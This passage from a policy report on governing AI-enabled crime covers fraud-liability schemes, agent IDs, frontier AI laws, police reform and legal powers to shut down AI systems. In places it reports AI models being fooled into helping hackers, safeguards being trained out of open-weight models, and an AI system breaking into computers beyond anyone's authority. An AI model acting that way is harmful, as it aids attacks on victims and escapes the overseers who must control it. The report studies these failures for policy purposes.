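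This is Anthropic's own account, and it also shows how monitoring fails. The false story worked long enough for some intrusions to succeed. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so a banned group can move to another company's model. Claude also slowed the hackers down by inventing passwords and exaggerating its discoveries, and better models may make these errors less often.

Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. A library entry for its misuse report of September 2026 lists 37 groups that the company tracks. If governments required every large AI company to report serious misuse to one office, investigators could follow a group from one model to the next. Governments would have to define "serious" narrowly, or companies would protect themselves by reporting thousands of innocent customers. Searching everyone's conversations also threatens privacy.

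### Checking customers and identifying agents

Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks would give investigators a name to start with, and a provider could refuse someone it had already banned. Criminals can try to evade the checks with shell companies, stolen accounts or a chain of resellers, so each reseller would have to verify its customers too. The checks would not reach agents that run on hijacked computers or on the offender's own machine.

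An agent could also carry its own ID. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss "agent IDs" that confirm that an agent has passed a test of obedience to the law. Government agents, banks and online marketplaces could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked one. Criminals could still build any number of agents without IDs, but those agents would struggle to open an account or sign a contract.

An ID needs a cryptographic signature, a code that others can check but cannot easily forge. Even then, the signature proves only who vouched for the agent. Someone might steal the credentials, or an owner might alter the agent after it passed the test. IDs also help little against break-ins, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw never has to show one.

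### Making banks, telecoms firms and platforms responsible

A fraudster usually has to reach a victim through a phone company or an online platform and then collect the money through a bank. If an attempt has to pass through three services and each independently blocks half of the attempts that reach it, one attempt in eight gets through. The services may not try to block fraud if the victim bears the whole loss, so several governments have moved some of the cost or responsibility onto them.

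Britain has gone furthest in refunding victims. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. Phone companies and online platforms pay nothing under this scheme, although UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says about 70 per cent of these frauds in 2024 began online.

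Singapore's rules, in force since December 2024, cover a narrower group of phishing frauds. A bank pays if it neglected a listed duty, such as alerting customers immediately to a payment. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms firm failed to block a fraudulent text message, the telecoms firm pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

Australia began with cooperation, opening its National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to share information between banks, telecoms firms, platforms and the police. In February 2025, Parliament passed a law that allows fines of more than A$50 million for companies that do too little to prevent scams.

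| Country | Change | Reported losses before | Reported losses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023 | A$3.1 billion in 2022 | A$2.0 billion in 2024 |
| Singapore | Shared responsibility for phishing, December 2024 | S$522 million in the first half of 2024 | S$456 million in the first half of 2025 |
| Britain | Compulsory refunds, October 2024 | About £230 million in the first half of 2024 | £258 million in the first half of 2025 |

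These figures come from the Australian centre, Singapore's police and UK Finance. They count different things, so they are useful only for tracking change within each country. Australia's losses fell by about a third while reported losses in the United States were rising, which suggests that something in Australia worked. Parliament passed the law threatening large fines after the fall, so that threat was not the cause. Better cooperation is a plausible one, but victims may also have reported less, or gangs may have turned to other countries.

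Singapore's losses fell by 13 per cent, but the new rules can explain only part of that. They do not cover frauds in which the victim knowingly sends the money, such as fake investments, which cause much of the damage. Large single cases, such as one victim's loss of about S$125 million in 2024, also distort the totals. In an earlier reform, in January 2023, Singapore began labelling text messages from unregistered senders as likely scams. Fraudsters could use messaging apps instead, and total losses barely changed that year, at S$652 million compared with S$661 million in 2022.

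In Britain the number of cases fell but losses rose by 12 per cent. Many banks had already refunded victims under a voluntary code, so the law changed less than it might seem. Refunds also move losses from victims to banks without reducing the recorded total. That helps people who would otherwise have lost their savings, but it does not show that fewer people are being deceived.

The Australian result supports joint action by all the services a fraudster uses. The British scheme is better at protecting victims than at preventing fraud, and it might prevent more if platforms that carry fraudulent advertisements also paid a share. The checks in all three countries have an important advantage over controls on AI, because a bank can stop a suspicious payment without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the message behind it.

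### The frontier AI laws

Three American states have placed duties on developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York law and compares it with those in California and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the audits that set Illinois apart. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives the accord's deadlines.

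| Measure | What developers must do, or have agreed to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Meet similar duties and have an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
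| White House accord (voluntary) | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

These measures require a developer to explain how it manages danger and to admit when something goes wrong, but unlike Waymo, it does not need a permit to release its product. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any such developer's revenue. A company that cares about its reputation may take the duties seriously anyway, but others could treat the fine as a price, as some of the purchasing agents did.

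Quick reporting could still have helped in the Hugging Face case, where investigators spent five days without knowing whose models had broken in. A 72-hour deadline helps only after a developer realises its own system is responsible, so developers need to monitor their internal tests as well as their customers. Audits could check this monitoring, but the first compulsory ones are more than a year away.

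The US government has mostly relied on cooperation from AI developers. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary way for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to ML Strategies. Two bills in Congress would go further. Forkast reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would lead to federal security standards for AI agents. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission's 20 AI cases so far have concerned deceptive marketing, not what agents do on their own. The other, a "Kill Switch" bill described in FindLaw's account of the Hugging Face break-in, aims to ensure that people can still intervene when an AI system threatens security.

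### Models that run beyond anyone's supervision

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The skills needed to find security flaws probably overlap too much with those needed to program well for a developer to remove only the former.

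Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after the model's release. By early December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). When people run the model on their own computers, Moonshot cannot watch for an espionage campaign, ban the people behind it or recall their copies. A state could fine a developer for publishing a dangerous model, but the copies would remain in use.

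Law-following design is equally fragile here. Bernardi and colleagues cite research showing that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its parameters, so an owner who wants an AI henchman could train away its refusals. They note that methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model are harder to undo. Moonshot's approach therefore suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse, though it achieved little in this case. It might achieve more in biology if dangerous knowledge there is easier to separate from ordinary skills.

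O'Keefe and colleagues mention the more drastic option of building AI chips that run only certified agents. This would restrict open-weight models too, but it would not affect chips already in use. Whoever issued the certificates could also decide which AI systems everyone else was allowed to run, which would give people who worry about coups good reason to object.

Controls outside the AI system are harder to get around. A fraudster with a private copy of Kimi still needs a phone number, an advertisement or a bank account, and his AI agents would lack an ID that a bank accepts. These controls are weakest against people who do not want money. Someone who uses a private model to shut down a hospital's computers doesn't have to pass a bank's checks, so the hospital depends on its own security and on how quickly the authorities can help.

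## Rebuilding police, courts and emergency powers

A hospital under attack from someone's private AI model needs police who recognise the method, a court that can get evidence from abroad before it disappears, and an official authorised to cut off the computers involved. As of late 2026, neither Britain nor the United States has fully settled who should do these jobs.

### A national team for AI-enabled crime

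A police force that sees two or three odd cases may not realise that other forces have seen the same thing. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) proposed a national team to bring such cases together. Joe Burton, a professor at Lancaster University, led the study with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

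The researchers found that criminals were still at an early stage in using AI but were speeding up, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child abuse images. British police lacked the tools to respond. They wanted an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime. The taskforce would record how criminal groups use AI, work with companies to make misuse harder, and use AI itself to disrupt the groups. Police intelligence would also shape the tests for AI models. For example, if a gang had found a way to make a chatbot write scam scripts, testers could try the same trick on the next model.

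Interviews are a good way to learn what investigators lack, but they don't reliably measure how fast a crime is growing. The case for the taskforce doesn't depend much on that rate, though, because nobody can measure it properly until someone collects the data.

The NCA told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would closely examine the proposals. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, which is rather different from what was proposed. It is a national centre at the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, with £75 million over three years. It has around 50 staff, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*. Its Policing AI Threat Hub will lead the response to AI-enabled crime and give forces tools to detect deepfakes.

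Most of PoliceAI's first-year work is meant to save officers' time. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), describes a kidnapping case in which software went through 800 hours of footage in three hours and helped produce an early guilty plea. The government expects the centre to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. England and Wales have roughly 146,000 officers, so this would add about 2 per cent, far less than the fourteenfold rise in charges needed for fraud victims to see charges as often as other victims do.

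The Online Crime Centre comes closer to matching the scale of fraud. *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad* (Markson, 2026) describes it as a partnership of government, police, intelligence agencies and companies, due to start in April 2026. In its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, the NCA expects banks, telecoms firms and technology companies to share data with each other on an unprecedented scale. Australia's scam losses fell after it opened a similar centre, which is better evidence than any yet available for PoliceAI.

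A false alarm could do more damage under this system, because if one bank wrongly suspects a customer, she might also lose her phone and email accounts. She should get notice and a quick appeal to someone independent. A shared warning should expire unless a company renews it with fresh evidence.

Responsibility is still split among several bodies, but the government plans to merge the NCA, Counter Terrorism Policing and the regional organised crime units into a National Police Service, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*. A single service could avoid the divisions that delayed the Japanese police response to Aum Shinrikyo, but it would hold far more information in one place. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that forces are developing AI tools with Palantir to analyse the contents of mobile phones. Officers should need a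 warrant to search such data for people they do not suspect, and an outside inspector should audit the search logs.

PoliceAI has promised a public register of AI tools and independent tests of their accuracy and bias. Those tests can show whether software identifies the right face, but not whether officers arrest people without checking the match. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, is still asking what safeguards and governance police technology needs.

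### American police without a plan

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and they mostly choose AI tools on their own. *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (National Policing Institute, 2026) draws on an April meeting with police leaders and analysts from 13 agencies. It reports that 83 per cent of the agencies had formally deployed an AI tool, while 44 per cent had trained no staff in AI. One participant warned that officers were already using AI without approval.

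The sample is small and unusual. The institute invited the participants, most came from the West Coast, and Microsoft, which sells AI, hosted and helped to fund the meeting. Neither percentage is a possible share of 13 agencies, but both would fit 18 answers, so the institute may have counted people instead. The meeting is reasonable evidence that some well-informed police leaders feel unprepared, but it cannot show how common the problem is.

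The institute wants a voluntary national strategy that prepares agencies before they buy anything. The strategy would train purchasing staff first, because the contract determines who owns the data and how to judge whether the product works. One agency at the meeting checked a seller's claims of success and found a basic flaw in the method. Technical staff can also save money. In San Diego County, a sheriff's deputy spent two weekends building a system that transcribes interviews, and the office expects it to cost less than $100,000 a year.

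Better preparation would help chiefs who want to use AI carefully but would do less about those who don't, so states could make funding depend on an outside audit. The institute notes that declaring a "human in the loop" achieves little by itself. An agency has to decide when someone checks the software's answer, how that person records the check and who is responsible if the answer is wrong.

### Getting evidence from abroad in time

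INTERPOL, the international police organisation, already runs a service that helps forces stop cross-border payments. In July 2024 a company in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fraudulent account in Timor-Leste and noticed the fraud four days later. Within two days of its report, the authorities had found and held back $39 million. A conventional request for legal assistance could easily have taken months.

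Europol's proposed rules on keeping data would prevent some evidence from being deleted, but investigators also need to obtain it quickly. An EU regulation adopted in 2023, which applies from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state directly order an internet company in another to hand over data. The company has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, which is soon enough to save records that it would delete after two weeks.

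Direct orders also give foreign investigators access to private messages, so a judge has to approve any order for the contents of messages. Authorities in the company's own country can object in some cases, for example to protect press freedom. The regulation doesn't help with a company outside the EU's reach, or with messages that the company cannot read.

### Faster courts and faster rules

Digital evidence slows fraud cases long before they reach a judge. According to the Home Office announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the average British fraud case contains more than 4 million documents, and the guidance on handling evidence dates from 1996. An officer who spent one minute on each document would need about 39 working years to get through them. Keir Starmer's government agreed to legislate to let police use AI for this work.

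Software could discard a document that would clear the defendant. If it rejects 3.9 million documents and lawyers find nothing relevant in a random sample of 3,000, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the rejected documents is relevant. That could still leave nearly 3,900 relevant documents unread, so the defence should be able to run its own searches.

Specialised tribunals can take simple disputes away from ordinary courts. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake, works mostly online and hears small claims of up to C$5,000. Most people use it without a lawyer, so it suits the kind of claim that AI has made easy to write. It cannot try crimes. A tribunal built for speed will sometimes make mistakes, so a superior court should be able to review the decisions of any similar body, as it can for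 this one.

Britain's temporary drug bans are a useful model for lawmaking. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban a new substance for up to a year while expert advisers study it. The ban lapses unless Parliament approves it within 40 days, and it does not make simple possession a crime. The advisers credited a 2015 ban on a group of stimulants with reducing their use. A similar power could cover a new AI-enabled method of attack. A quick order could have covered people who released altered copies of the ILOVEYOU worm, though it would have come too late for the worm's creator.

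The US Commerce Department also issues some rules before asking for public comment, as it did with its 2022 controls on AI chips. Companies then have to obey a rule before anyone outside government has had a chance to point out its flaws. An automatic expiry date makes officials justify keeping the rule after they have heard the objections.

Legislatures can also let an agency update a law's technical details. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold could become useless if training gets cheaper. The European Commission can change it unless the European Parliament or the member states block the change. This works well for thresholds and lists, but legislatures should still vote on new offences, because an agency that could define serious crimes on its own would have too much power.

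### Looking for attacks nobody has imagined

The 9/11 Commission wanted government to make imagination part of its routine. A common way to do this is to use a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker and looks for ways through a defence. The CIA set up a "Red Cell" just after the 2001 attacks to challenge its analysts' assumptions. Much of its work is secret, and disasters that a team like this prevented are hard to count.

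Before those attacks, a red team at the Federal Aviation Administration had tested airport security by trying to smuggle weapons past the screeners. One of its leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, told the Commission that the team usually succeeded and that managers ignored the results. A new team for AI-enabled threats would fail in the same way if nobody had to respond to its findings. A named official should have to reply to each serious finding within, say, 30 days, and send a copy of the reply to a legislative committee. The team needs no power to watch real people. If it comes across a suspect, police can apply for a warrant.

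AI could produce thousands of attack plans overnight, which would overwhelm a security team with speculation. The team would do better to pick a few that would cause great harm and are easy to test. For example, a hospital can find out in an afternoon whether its staff would follow instructions given in a cloned voice.

Red teams also need to learn from real incidents, including ones that did little damage. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services, data centres and some IT companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. The government has promised only to review whether the Bill's rules should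 cover its own services, so the new law might not require a department to report such an attack.

Some members of the House of Lords support an amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, that would remove the duty to report data centre incidents that merely "could have had" a significant impact. This would save companies paperwork, but near misses can reveal weaknesses before they cause serious harm. American aviation has collected reports of them since 1976. Pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report within ten days. AI companies could have similar protection for honest reports, with independent audits to catch those that hide incidents.

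Incidents in which an AI system acts beyond anyone's authority need a separate plan, because there may be no suspect to arrest. There may also be no known company to send a shutdown order to, as in the first five days after the Hugging Face break-in. The plan should therefore start with isolating the victim's computers and preserving the evidence, while an official asks every large developer to check its own tests within hours. That request should cover only test records, so that an emergency is not used as an excuse to read customers' conversations.

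### Who can order a shutdown

A company can normally switch off its own model without an order, so legal power matters when it refuses. Even a willing company may be unable to shut its model down if it has not made the technical preparations. No American law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems, according to a campaigner quoted by Computer Weekly.

The US government has forced one shutdown of AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it cut off everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce most likely relied on export law, which the government had never before used to control access to an AI model.

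The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House official, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that the result could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June after private negotiations. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that Commerce never published a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied it.

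The order was fast, but the legal power behind it is narrow and uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and in January the US House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. A company that could check users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. The order controlled who could use the models, so a similar one might not stop American staff from running an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

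According to the law firm Spencer Fane, five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which legal powers and standards it meant to use.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after certain incidents, including a loss of control (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026)). Developers would have to keep the technical means to comply. The response could escalate from a slowdown to a full shutdown, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

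British ministers have no shutdown power written specifically for AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed one with help from the campaign group ControlAI. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister could do this only if an attack or failure that AI had helped to cause created a catastrophic risk, so a warning alone would not be enough. Data centres would have to practise receiving and carrying out the order. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones put forward similar powers in the House of Lords.

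Until Parliament passes something like this, ministers might turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Governments did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and no court has decided whether it could justify shutting down an AI system. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer for refusing. That procedure is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than to stopping an attack that is already spreading.

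If an AI agent is running on hijacked computers, police may be able to get a warrant to remove it. In 2021 a Texas court let the FBI delete hackers' software from hundreds of American computers without telling the owners first. Removing an agent with copies in several countries would require a warrant or the government's cooperation in each country. Courts also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

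A mistaken shutdown can also hurt people. British lawmakers noted that hospitals and companies were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Maldonado wants written notice, time to fix the problem, a right of appeal and proof that the same ability is not already available elsewhere. Those steps are fair for a disputed weakness in a product, but too slow for an AI system that is already attacking hospitals. In an emergency, the government could order a shutdown immediately, but the order would lapse unless a judge approved it within 72 hours.

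Sobel's amendment would do some of this. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could change or cancel requirements that officials had enforced directly and order compensation. But the amendment sets no end date for a shutdown.

### The Manchester Compact and states that shelter offenders

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four "guardrails":

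- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Shared incident reports could be very useful, since an agent can attack a company in one country while running in another. The first guardrail would be much harder to enforce. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend. If a government signed that promise, no inspector could confirm that it had kept it. A 24-hour deadline for warning other countries would be easier to check. Any inspectors who see companies' secrets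 should come from several countries and not answer to any single one.

Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore ask other governments for commitments it has not yet made binding at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

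None of the four guardrails requires a country to hand over criminals. The core members of NoName057(16) live in Russia, which belongs to the G20. Sheltering criminals is a political choice, and governments sometimes reverse it, as Cuba did with hijackers. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware group REvil at America's request, but cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

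A government may tolerate hackers who attack only its rivals, but an AI system outside anyone's control could also damage the country it runs in. So even states that will never agree on extradition might agree to warn each other about such systems and shut them down.

Police can sometimes seize an offender's money when they cannot arrest the offender. In October 2025 American prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin from the head of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running fraud centres. Owners need a real chance to contest such a seizure in court, because it can happen before anyone is convicted. Seizing money does not help against people who attack for political reasons, or against an AI agent that nobody profits from.

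| Failure | Remedy | Evidence | Cost to liberty, and the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces miss patterns in AI-enabled crime | A national threat team that shares data with companies | Fair: British interviews and Australia's lower scam losses | A false alarm could cut someone off from several services. Notice, appeal, and warnings that expire |
| Police buy AI they cannot check | Training, independent tests and a public register | Weak: one meeting of 13 American agencies | Low for the training, higher for the tools. Warrants and outside audits |
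| Evidence disappears before a foreign court acts | Direct orders with short deadlines | Promising, but the EU deadlines are new | Foreign investigators can obtain private messages. A judge's approval |
| Courts take too long | AI review of evidence and online tribunals | Fair for small claims, little for criminal trials | More mistakes. Random checks, defence searches and review by a higher court |
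| Law lags behind new methods | Temporary bans and updates by agencies | Fair: British drug bans | Officials may ban harmless activity. Expiry after a year and a vote in the legislature |
| Nobody acts on warnings | Red teams that officials must answer, and reports of near misses | Good for aviation reports, mixed for red teams | Low. No surveillance without a warrant |
| Nobody clearly has the power to stop an AI system | A shutdown law with regular drills | Thin: one disputed order in June 2026 | High, since a government could punish a company or cut off hospitals. A judge's approval within 72 hours and a report to the legislature |
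| States shelter offenders | Confiscation and agreements on shared dangers | Mixed: Cuba cooperated, Russia stopped | People can lose property without a conviction. A full court hearing |
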